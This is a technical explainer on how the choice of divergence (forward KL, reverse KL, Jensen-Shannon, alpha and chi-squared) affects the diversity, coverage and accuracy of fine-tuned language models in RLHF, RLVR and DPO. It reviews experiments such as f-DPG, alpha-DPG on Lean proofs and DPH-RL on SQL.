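A text can receive a pseudo-reward only if the model samples it. Suppose that a group of texts has a probability of 0.1 under the target but only 0.0001 under the model, and that the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every text in the group. The average pull toward restoring the group is its probability under the model times its pseudo-reward, which is about 0.1 under forward KL and 0.0007 under reverse KL. Forward KL is the only divergence in the table whose average pull does not shrink toward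 zero as the model's probability for the group does.

However, that average is hard to estimate from samples. A batch of 256 texts has only a 2.5% chance of containing a member of the group, so most updates contain no information about these texts. When a batch does contain one, that text dominates the update, because its importance weight is 1,000, more than four times the combined weight of the rest of the batch.

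### Why reverse KL cannot fit a target with hard zeros

The target π₀·b gives zero probability to every text that breaks the constraint, but a standard language model gives each of these texts some probability. Reverse KL is therefore infinite for every such model, as with the RLVR target in the first section. In f-DPG, each sample that breaks the constraint would get a pseudo-reward of −∞, which leaves no usable gradient. Forward KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon give finite values.

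To include reverse KL in their comparisons, Go and colleagues also used a soft version of the target, π₀·exp(b/β)/Z. Softening changes the target more for rare features than for common ones. At β = 0.1, the soft target multiplies the base model's odds of a text containing a given word by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. "Amazing" then rises from about one text in 1,000 to 96% of texts, but "Wikileaks" reaches only 15%. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski and colleagues kept the target's hard zeros and used α-divergences between the two KLs, which remain finite even so.

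### Experiments with GPT-2

In 2023, Go and colleagues compared four divergences for fitting a language model to a target distribution, mostly using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They chose the training settings to suit forward KL, the method they hoped to improve on, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain forward KL's results.

The first task was to write texts with positive sentiment. The reward was the log probability a classifier gave to "positive", and β was 0.1. All four versions had the same target, so any systematic difference between them comes from how each was fitted to it.

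| Fitting divergence | Entropy | Similarity between samples (Self-BLEU-5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest entropy. Its samples were the most similar to each other, but they also had the lowest perplexity under a separate language model, which suggests that they were more fluent. The gap in entropy is no larger than the reported spread of 8 to 10, but the gap in similarity is several times its spread of 0.01. The reverse-KL model had a much lower reverse KL to the target than the others, but its training did not reduce the other three divergences. Training the other models reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

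This is direct evidence that fitting with reverse KL can make a model less varied than its target. The less varied model is still the best of the four by the standard RLHF objective, which ranks models by their reverse KL to this target.

The results differed when the task was to include a particular word. Averaged over four words, the share of texts containing the word was 45% with forward KL, 60% with both total variation and reverse KL, and 66% with Jensen-Shannon. Forward KL did worse than the others even when Go and colleagues measured the distance to the target by forward KL itself. Reverse KL again tended to produce lower entropy, but its samples were about as similar to each other as those from the other three versions.

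On a biography task where every subject was meant to be a scientist and half were meant to be women, reverse KL gave the best results, again with lower entropy, and forward KL gave the worst. The target used finite weights for both constraints, so it had no hard zeros. The goal of another task was to make texts about Muslims as respectful as texts about Christians, as scored by a classifier. The average score for texts about Muslims rose from 68% to 80% of the score for texts about Christians. Total variation did poorly because its pseudo-reward is noisiest near the target, and the base model was already close to it.

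Jensen-Shannon also came closer to the target than forward KL in two tasks with prompts. One required news summaries to mention at least four names, all from the article, and the other required Python functions to compile. Go and colleagues conclude that no divergence is best for every task. In their comparison of alignment with diversity, reverse KL and forward KL were at opposite extremes, and no other divergence beat Jensen-Shannon on both.

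Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher on alignment, but the ranking of the divergences stayed broadly the same. They expect this to hold for still larger models, though they tested only a narrow range. GPT-3, released in 2020, was already more than a hundred times as large as their largest model.

### When the model can represent the target exactly

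In all these tasks, the model may have been unable to match the target. Go and colleagues therefore ran a test in which an exact match was possible. They started from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and used the original GPT-2 as the target. The two have the same architecture, so the model could match the target exactly if its parameters returned to their original values.

With reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, as on the sentiment task, but then recovered, and the model converged to the target. The mode-seeking phase was temporary because a narrower distribution was no longer the best available compromise. Training on film reviews had also damaged the model's ability to summarize news articles, and f-DPG largely restored it without using any summaries.

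The ablation supports the view that reverse KL loses variety permanently only when the model cannot fit the target, but it is one favorable case. Stopping the run during the early drop would still have left a narrow model. In Dymetman's small example, described in the first section, the model collapsed at small β even though it could represent the target. The targets may explain the difference. Unlike the GPT-2 target, Dymetman's separates correct answers from wrong ones. At small β, the pseudo-rewards of correct and wrong answers that are equally far from their base-model probabilities differ by 1/β, which can outweigh the differences among correct answers.

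### Why forward KL lagged

Forward KL also made slow progress in the ablation, and the model moved away from the target as measured by total variation distance. A mismatch between model and target therefore cannot fully explain forward KL's weak results. Go and colleagues suggest noisy gradients as a cause, citing the large standard deviation of the forward KL pseudo-rewards.

A large standard deviation alone does not show this, because the average gradient may be larger too. At the start of training toward the soft "amazing" target with β = 0.1, the pseudo-rewards for texts with and without the word differ by about 957 under forward KL and by 10 under reverse KL. The average gradient for the word's overall frequency is about 96 times as large under forward KL, and so is its noise. The Adam optimizer, which Go and colleagues used, largely cancels such differences in scale. Noise becomes a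 handicap later, when the model underweights some of the target's texts far more than others and a single rare sample can dominate a batch.

Larger batches should help if noise is the problem. They did reduce the variance of forward KL's pseudo-rewards, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences with batches of 2,048 texts. Either the remaining noise was enough to slow its training, or something else contributed.

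Forward KL can do much better when the target is a language model that can be sampled directly. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a teacher model. Accuracy on questions about recent news was 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL, and accuracy on a tool-use task was 66% and 56%. The comparison kept the training settings of the main experiments, which used forward KL, so it may understate how well reverse KL can do. Still, the results suggest that Go and colleagues' findings reflect the difficulty of estimating forward KL from the model's own samples more than a defect in forward KL as an objective.

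## Whether mass-covering divergences keep rare correct solutions

Some hard problems have only a few correct solutions, all of them rare under the base model. Mass-covering divergences should in theory keep fine-tuning from eliminating these solutions. The GPT-2 experiments in the previous section could not test this because they included no hard problems.

Two groups have since tested the idea in RLVR, one on mathematical proofs and the other mainly on database queries. Both found that models trained with a mass-covering divergence solved more problems at high k than models trained with plain GRPO. But in the proof experiment an ordinary KL penalty did about as well, and in the database experiment the researchers changed the training data along with the divergence.

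### How α-DPG scores answers

Kruszewski and colleagues use the base model's distribution with wrong answers removed as the target. They train a model to match this target with α-DPG, a version of f-DPG that uses α-divergences. As α goes from 0 to 1, the divergence moves from forward KL toward reverse KL.

As in f-DPG, each sampled answer gets a pseudo-reward. A wrong answer always gets −1, because its probability under the target is zero. A correct answer y gets

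(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

up to a maximum of 10, where p(y) is its probability under the target and π(y) its probability under the current model. The table shows how α changes these scores.

| α | Correct answer, 100 times too rare | Correct answer, 100 times too common | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99, capped at 10 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.37 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −1 |

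At α = 0, a correct answer that is far too common scores almost as badly as a wrong one, and correct answers that are too rare get a large bonus. At α = 0.999, all correct answers score about 0 and all wrong ones score −1, which is the ordinary 0-or-1 reward shifted down by one, with no KL penalty.

The cap stops a few rare answers from dominating the updates, and Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable without it when α was 0.5 or less. But it also weakens forward KL's pull toward restoring rare solutions, the property that matters most for keeping them. In the previous section's example of texts that the model produced 1,000 times too rarely, the cap would cut the average pull from about 0.1 to 0.001, not far above reverse KL's 0.0007.

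Computing p(y) also requires Z, the share of the base model's answers to a problem that are correct. The main runs estimated Z from the same four answers they trained on, by summing π₀/π over the correct ones and dividing by four. If only one of the four is correct, that answer alone determines the estimate, so p/π is 4 whether the answer is common or rare. The algorithm can therefore favor a rare proof over a common one only when it samples at least two correct proofs of the same theorem in one step. With this estimate, p/π cannot exceed 4, so the cap should matter mainly when Z comes from other samples. Computing Z in advance from 128 base-model answers did not clearly improve results.

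### Accuracy and coverage on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They used about 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 of them for testing. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step. Most methods sampled four proofs for each of 128 problems, but the run that trained directly on pass@k and the one that gave extra credit for unlikely proofs sampled 32 for each of 16 problems. The researchers sampled 256 proofs per test problem, so pass@256 is the share of the 200 problems that a model solved at least once.

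| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.95 | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
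| GRPO with extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training on pass@k directly | 55.9 | 87.5 |

GRPO without a penalty raised accuracy by almost 15 points over the base model but solved 11 fewer problems within 256 attempts. α-DPG at α = 0.25 raised accuracy by 6.7 points and solved four more problems than the base model. Increasing α to 0.9 improved accuracy by another five points but reduced the number of problems solved by five. Above 0.9, that number dropped toward GRPO's.

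However, the results are noisy. The scores at α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 are almost identical, but pass@256 was 86.0% in the first run and 81.5% in the second, a difference of nine problems. ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm without a KL penalty, had about the same accuracy as GRPO and solved seven more problems.

GRPO with β = 0.1 solved 174 problems, one more than the base model and three fewer than the best α-DPG run. The three-problem gap is too small to rank the two methods. Even if the two models differed on only those three problems, there would be a one-in-four chance of the same model solving all three if the methods were equally good. On this benchmark, a strong penalty toward the base model preserved coverage about as well as a mass-covering fit did, with similar accuracy.

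However, the penalty in that run may have acted as a forward KL instead of a reverse KL. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the penalty had the gradient of forward KL at each token, as described in an earlier section.

Neither model came close to its target. At β = 0.1, the target is more than 99% accurate on any problem that the base model solves at least 1% of the time, but the trained model was right only 61% of the time. The α-DPG target is always right, but the model trained at α = 0.25 reached only 62% accuracy. Both models may have kept their coverage partly because they had changed less. Stopping an unpenalized GRPO run at 62% accuracy would show whether a low α preserves coverage better than training less does.

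### Why coverage falls as α approaches 1

Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that separates accuracy from variety. Let a be the model's accuracy on a problem, and let π_c be its distribution over correct answers alone, rescaled to sum to one. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence D_α from the model to the target is

(1 − a^α)/(α(1 − α)) + a^α·D_α(π_c, p).

The first term measures the probability lost to wrong answers, and the second measures how far the proportions among correct answers are from those of the base model. Raising accuracy from 62% to 72% lowers the first term by about 0.15 when α is near zero and by about 100 when α is 0.999. The second term stays small compared with that drop of 100. For example, a model that keeps only one of ten equally likely proofs has a reverse KL of ln 10, or about 2.3, to the correct proportions.

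At α = 0.999, the divergence therefore measures little besides accuracy. Dividing the standard RLHF objective by β gives accuracy a weight of 1/β, so α = 0.999 is comparable to a β of about 0.001. Because almost nothing in the objective favors variety at high α, those runs are poor evidence about reverse KL at the stronger penalties that some developers use. The only run with such a penalty, GRPO at β = 0.1, kept its coverage.

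### Which problems the models lost

Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. They called a problem easy if at least 80% of the proofs were correct, medium at 20% to 80%, and hard below 20%. A problem counted as unsolved if all 256 attempts failed.

| Method | Problems lost | Problems gained | Moved from medium to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
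| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 16 | 6 | 53 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 34 |

The largest changes were among the 45 problems that were hard for the base model. At α = 0.999, 14 became easy and 14 became unsolvable. At α = 0.25, none became easy, 14 became medium and three became unsolvable.

The paper's chart shows 24 lost problems for GRPO without a penalty. That count implies a pass@256 of 75.5%, but the paper's main results report 81.0%, so the count probably comes from a different evaluation. At 81.0%, the net loss is 11 problems.

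A model can appear to lose a few problems by chance. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it will still fail all 256 attempts in 37% of tests. Losing three problems and gaining four or seven is therefore compatible with no real change in what the model can solve. The 16 losses at α = 0.999 are harder to explain by chance, especially since two of those problems were of medium difficulty for the base model.

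The proofs themselves showed the same pattern. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the lemmas each model cited, averaged over problems. It was 4.14 for the base model, 3.94 for GRPO with β = 0.1, 3.87 for α-DPG at α = 0.25, and about 2.6 for GRPO without a penalty. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with GRPO without a penalty produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

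### Rehearsing stored answers

*The Choice of Divergence* introduces DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid Reinforcement Learning), which adds a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon loss on answers that the base model wrote before training. It works in four steps:

1. Sample eight answers to every training prompt from the base model. Prompts with at least six correct answers form the rehearsal set, and the others form the exploration set. (For Qwen models, the threshold was seven.)
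2. Sample one more answer to each rehearsal prompt and store it if it is correct. Otherwise, remove the prompt from the rehearsal set.
3. During training, use the exploration prompts for ordinary RLVR with no KL penalty.
4. At the same time, use the rehearsal prompts only to reduce the chosen divergence on the stored answers, with no reward.

With forward KL, the method amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on easy prompts alongside reinforcement learning on harder ones. The paper describes the rehearsal as a form of experience replay, which mixes old examples into new training to prevent forgetting.

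The method does not directly protect rare solutions to hard problems, because the rehearsal set contains no hard prompts and a single sample from an easy prompt will usually be one of the base model's common answers. If the fine-tuned model keeps rare solutions, it must be because rehearsal on easy prompts also limits how the model changes on hard ones.

The choice between the two losses matters when there are few stored answers. The main SQL experiment had 2,248, and at the reported batch sizes each could appear in training about 24 times. On a single stored answer, the forward-KL loss keeps falling until the answer has a probability of 1, so repeated training encourages memorization, whereas the Jensen-Shannon loss is lowest when the answer has the same probability as under the base model.

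### Results on SQL and mathematics

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using training questions from the Bird benchmark. They tested it on other Bird questions, on Spider, a second SQL benchmark, and on six mathematics tests unrelated to the training. In the table, "greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over the six tests, with k between 8 and 64. Neither GRPO nor DAPO had a KL penalty here.

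| Model | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Untrained mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Bird, the dataset used for training, forward and reverse KL had nearly the same pass@16, and every trained model scored below the base model. Forward KL was about five points ahead of reverse KL on Spider and more than 12 points ahead in mathematics, where it kept the average at the base model's level. However, the Spider and mathematics results measure how much the model forgot about other tasks, not whether it lost rare solutions to the problems it trained on.

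Some of the differences depend on very few questions. AIME24, one of the mathematics tests, has only 30 problems, and the reverse-KL model solved three fewer of them than the GRPO model. Those three problems account for more than 40% of the gap between the two models' averages. The researchers also trained each method three times and selected the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird. Selecting the best of several runs tends to favor methods whose results vary more.

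Training on mathematics produced a similar ranking. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven tests was 65.4% for the base model, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen-Shannon. Llama's coverage fell under every method, from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL and to 54.4% with forward KL. For a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, pass@16 on Bird rose from 79.8% to 80.8% with forward KL and 81.9% with Jensen-Shannon, but fell to 78.8% with GRPO. That experiment did not include a reverse-KL run.

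For the most direct test of variety, researchers built a base model that answered SQL questions in five styles. After fine-tuning it, they sampled 32 answers per question. Most answers were in a single style with reverse KL, while several styles remained with forward KL.

### Direction, data or strength

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes these gains to mass-covering divergences. But its reverse-KL baseline differs from DPH-RL in several other ways. The baseline applies the penalty to all prompts, including hard ones, and computes it on the model's own samples, correct or not. It uses no stored answers, and its anchor is the whole base model, including its mistakes.

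The two methods may not even differ in KL direction. According to the paper, the baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation, and Yao and colleagues note that GRPO code commonly uses the k3 loss. If this code did too, the "reverse-KL" baseline's average gradient at each token was that of forward KL. The comparison would then mostly measure the benefit of rehearsing correct base-model answers.

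A clean test would keep the prompts and stored answers fixed and change only the divergence. The paper comes close with its α-divergence runs, which use the same rehearsal set as the forward-KL run. (It numbers the family in the opposite direction, so its α = 0.2 is 0.8 here.) On mathematics, which the runs did not train on, the run at α = 0.8, close to reverse KL, averaged 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for DAPO and 61.0% for forward KL. Rehearsing stored answers with a divergence close to reverse KL therefore achieved almost two-thirds of forward KL's gain over DAPO.

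The remaining differences could reflect the strength of each loss. The table below shows how strongly each loss pulls on a stored answer whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its base-model value. The pull is 1,000 times the multiplier on ∇log π, which includes the weight that the researchers gave the loss.

| Rehearsal loss | Weight | Pull | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
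| Jensen-Shannon | 0.01 | 0.9 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| α = 0.8 (near reverse KL) | 0.01 | 2.9 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 4.3 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.2 (near forward KL) | 0.01 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 10 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.2 | 17 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

Pass@16 tends to rise as the pull toward the reference model gets stronger, whichever divergence is used. Increasing the weight of the Jensen-Shannon loss from 0.01 to 0.2 raised pass@16 on Bird by 4.3 points. Moving from α = 0.8 to forward KL at a fixed weight raised it by 2.5 points but also made the pull more than three times as strong, so the runs do not show that the direction of the divergence matters at equal strength.

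The choice of data mattered at least as much. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the Jensen-Shannon loss and varied how many of a prompt's eight answers had to be correct for the prompt to enter the rehearsal set.

| Correct answers required | Rehearsal prompts | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
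| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| No threshold | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Without a threshold, every prompt was used for both exploration and rehearsal, so the stored answers included correct solutions to hard problems. This was the only run to exceed the base model's pass@16 of 75.0% on Bird, but its greedy answers were less accurate than GRPO's. The researchers advise against this setting because a single correct answer out of eight is a biased sample, and the model can satisfy both the reward and the rehearsal loss by copying it. Still, of the configurations they tried, it was the best for a developer who cares mainly about coverage.

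The strictest threshold also did well, although only 8% of the training prompts qualified. In that run, the researchers stored all eight correct answers to each prompt instead of one, so the model rehearsed more than twice as many distinct answers as under the six-of-eight threshold, from fewer than a third as many prompts. The larger number of answers may explain why Spider pass@16 was three points higher, but the number of prompts changed too.

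DPH-RL is good evidence that rehearsing correct base-model answers preserves abilities that plain RLVR erodes. Isolating the effect of KL direction would require applying reverse KL to the same prompts, with a correct gradient and comparable strength.

### Comparisons with other anchors

Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL did better than forward KL in their corrected version of GRPO, which accounts for how each token affects the KL at later tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with a penalty toward the frozen starting model, applied to every prompt. With k3-type estimators for both directions, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six tests, and forward KL was ahead on AIME25. Reverse KL scored 84.8% on MATH500 and averaged 52.4% over all six tests, compared with 75.6% and 47.8% for forward KL.

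They suggest that forward KL kept the outputs more random than is useful in mathematics. But the gap changed when they subtracted a rough estimate of the average future penalty from each token's penalty. The reverse-KL average then fell to 47.9% and the forward-KL average to 46.4%.

This experiment also provides little evidence about preserving rare solutions. The starting model's pass@16 averaged only 36%, and training raised it substantially under both KL directions, so the scores mainly reflect new learning. Both penalties also used the trained model's own samples. If the model had stopped producing a solution, this forward KL penalty could not restore it, whereas DPH-RL would keep rehearsing any solution it had stored.

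*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAR (Dual-regularized Advantage Regression), an RLHF method that uses scores from a reward model or another language model. DAR combines two reverse-KL penalties, although the paper once calls them forward. One penalizes distance from the starting model π₀, and the other penalizes distance from the current model π_t, which changes during training. If the first penalty has a share w of the total weight, the two are equivalent to a single reverse-KL penalty toward a reference distribution proportional to π₀^w·π_t^(1−w).

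These penalties determine only the target. DAR fits the model to it by minimizing forward KL, using supervised training on weighted samples from the current model. He et al. also tested a variant, DAO, which optimizes the same penalized objective by policy gradient and therefore minimizes reverse KL to the same target. DAO's reward collapsed during training, while DAR remained stable and reached higher rewards.

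That result favors forward KL as a fitting divergence, but the stability may have come from other features of DAR. DAR caps each sample's weight at 20. With β = 0.05, a value He and colleagues used in their ablations, any response that scores more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches this cap, unless it has become much more likely than it was under the starting model. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning on above-average responses. They also measured rewards and win rates, not how many different good responses the model could still produce.

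The moving reference also lets the model move further from the starting model than a fixed reference with the same β would. If the reward were fixed and every round reached its target exactly, the model would converge to a distribution proportional to π₀·exp(r/(wβ)). This is the usual RLHF target with a penalty coefficient of wβ, which is 0.005 when w is 0.1 and β is 0.05. When He and colleagues set w to zero, which removes the anchor to the starting model, the responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-response marker.

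## Other divergences in training on preference data

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a fixed set of answer pairs in which judges have marked the better answer, whereas reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training. DPO has no separate reward model, and its loss contains no explicit penalty. But the derivation of that loss assumes a reverse-KL penalty, and assuming a different divergence leads to a different loss.

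### How DPO works without a reward model

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which judges prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A reward gap of zero means judges are evenly split, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% prefer y_w. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives DPO from this model in four steps.

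1. Start from the RLHF target, π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
2. Solve for the reward: r(y) = β·log u(y) + β·log Z, where u = π/π₀ as before.
3. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, and the gap is β·log u_w − β·log u_l.
4. Put this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and train π to make the judges' choices as likely as possible.

The loss for each pair is therefore −log σ(β·log u_w − β·log u_l). Training requires only the probabilities of the two answers under the new model and the base model.

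The changes in probability can be very large. If 90% of judges prefer one answer and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when u_w is 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times u_l. This is possible because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely to begin with. Making each token of a 200-token answer about 12% more likely is enough to raise the answer's probability by this factor.

### Replacing the logarithm

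Wang and colleagues generalized DPO to other penalties and called the result f-DPO. At the optimum, an answer with positive probability satisfies f′(u) = (r − λ)/β, so its reward is β·f′(u) + λ. The constant λ depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss becomes

−log σ(β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l)).

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the DPO loss again. The table shows what each loss requires to fit a 90% preference at β = 0.1 if only one of the two answers changes in probability.

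| Penalty | f′(u) | Rise in the preferred answer | Fall in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 3.5 billion-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | No rise is enough | 7 billion-fold |
| Forward KL | −1/u | No rise is enough | 23-fold |

Under forward KL, making the preferred answer more common can add at most β to the reward gap. Here β is 0.1 and the gap needed is 2.2, so the model has to fit strong preferences mainly by making rejected answers less common, and a modest reduction in their probability is enough.

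The cancellation fails for chi-squared because the optimal model under that penalty can give an answer zero probability. In the earlier four-answer example, the harmful answer has zero probability whether its reward is 0 or −100, so the optimal model's probabilities don't determine the reward. An exact formula needs an extra term for each zero-probability answer, and these terms differ between answers, so they don't cancel. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon avoid the problem because their optimal models never give an answer zero probability.

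Total variation also gives training no gradient to follow. Its f′ is ½ for any answer that has become more common and −½ for any that has become rarer, so the gap can only be β, 0 or −β, and small changes in the model leave the loss the same.

### What the f-DPO experiments found

Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. For a given distance from the base model, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm, even though PPO had access to the true reward. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon in between.

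But some of the PPO baselines were weak. Training was unstable when the researchers subtracted a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward, and they attribute the instability to the wide range of the penalty's values. The gradient was probably also wrong. Their forward-KL penalty on a response is ρ·log ρ, with ρ = π₀/π, which is positive for responses that have become rarer and negative for those that have become more common. PPO treats the reward as a constant, so subtracting this penalty pushes the model further from the base, as putting k3 in the reward can. A second version of PPO that applied the penalty as a separate loss did better, but f-DPO still beat it.

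The main comparison of divergences used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favors the answer that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers measured diversity on 25 answers per prompt. (Their α = 0.3 is 0.7 in the numbering used here.)

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Similarity between samples (Self-BLEU) | Share of distinct word pairs |
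|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises steadily as the divergence approaches forward KL, but accuracy falls almost to chance. The forward-KL model may have kept its diversity because it learned little from the preferences. The table has one model per divergence, so it doesn't show whether reverse KL with a larger β would have given the same diversity at the same accuracy.

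Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, was simpler than switching to forward KL and increased variety more. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 reduced the reverse-KL model's Self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798, while the forward-KL model scored 0.834 at temperature 1.0.

Accuracy on pairs also did not fully predict answer quality. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, Jensen-Shannon did better than reverse KL. It also beat the α-divergences, which were slightly ahead of forward KL.

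These results date from 2023 and come from small models. The RLVR experiments in the previous section used larger models but trained on checkable answers, so they do not replicate f-DPO.

### The forward KL inside DPO

DPO assumes a reverse-KL penalty but, unlike RLHF, does not fit the model to the resulting target with reverse KL. According to Liu, Fang and colleagues, the developers of EXO, a related method, argue that DPO in practice minimizes forward KL, and that this biases the result when the model can only approximate the optimum.

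Suppose a share p of judges prefer y_w in a single pair, and the model's probabilities imply a share q. The average loss on that pair is −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q), which equals the KL from the judges' distribution to the model's, plus a constant. This is a forward KL because the judges' distribution is the first argument and the model's is the second.

The second section showed that this objection is sound if the standard RLHF objective is the right measure of a model. But DPO's forward KL is not mass-covering in the usual sense, because it compares preferences between the two answers in each pair rather than probabilities across all possible answers. Training can lower the probability of an answer that appears in no pair without directly increasing the loss.

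Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, which makes the problem worse. The observed share p is then 1, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, even beyond the 3.5 billion-fold ratio that would match a 90% preference. Only the other pairs, the limits of the model or ending training early can stop the gap from growing.

### A stronger penalty on large increases

Huang and colleagues designed their method, χPO, to limit such overfitting. It replaces log u in the DPO loss with

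φ(u) = u + log u.

This function is the derivative of ½(u − 1)² + u·log u, so χPO corresponds to the mixture of chi-squared and KL described earlier, whose KL part lets the constant cancel. χPO also limits the size of the implied reward gap for each pair.

The log u term dominates for answers that have become much rarer, so χPO behaves like DPO there, while the u term dominates for answers that have become much more common. To fit a 90% preference at β = 0.1 by changing only the preferred answer, χPO has to make that answer about 20 times as likely, whereas DPO has to make it 3.5 billion times as likely.

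The argument for a chi-squared penalty is that it limits how much reward errors can grow during training. A reward learned from the base model's answers is accurate for similar answers, but training changes how often each answer appears. Let C be the average of u over the new model's answers. C is 1 for the base model and 100 for a model that always gives one answer that the base model gives 1% of the time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the new model's answers is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 when C is 4 and at most 0.5 when C is 100. C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing that divergence directly limits √C.

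From this, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee relative to any comparison policy, meaning any policy one might hope to match. With n pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is calculated for the comparison policy alone. χPO can therefore compete with a good policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. Earlier guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the policies that training could produce, which may be extremely large.

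The guarantee assumes that the pairs came from the base model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the optimum. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. This factor is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the result is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many pairs a developer needs. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including circular ones.

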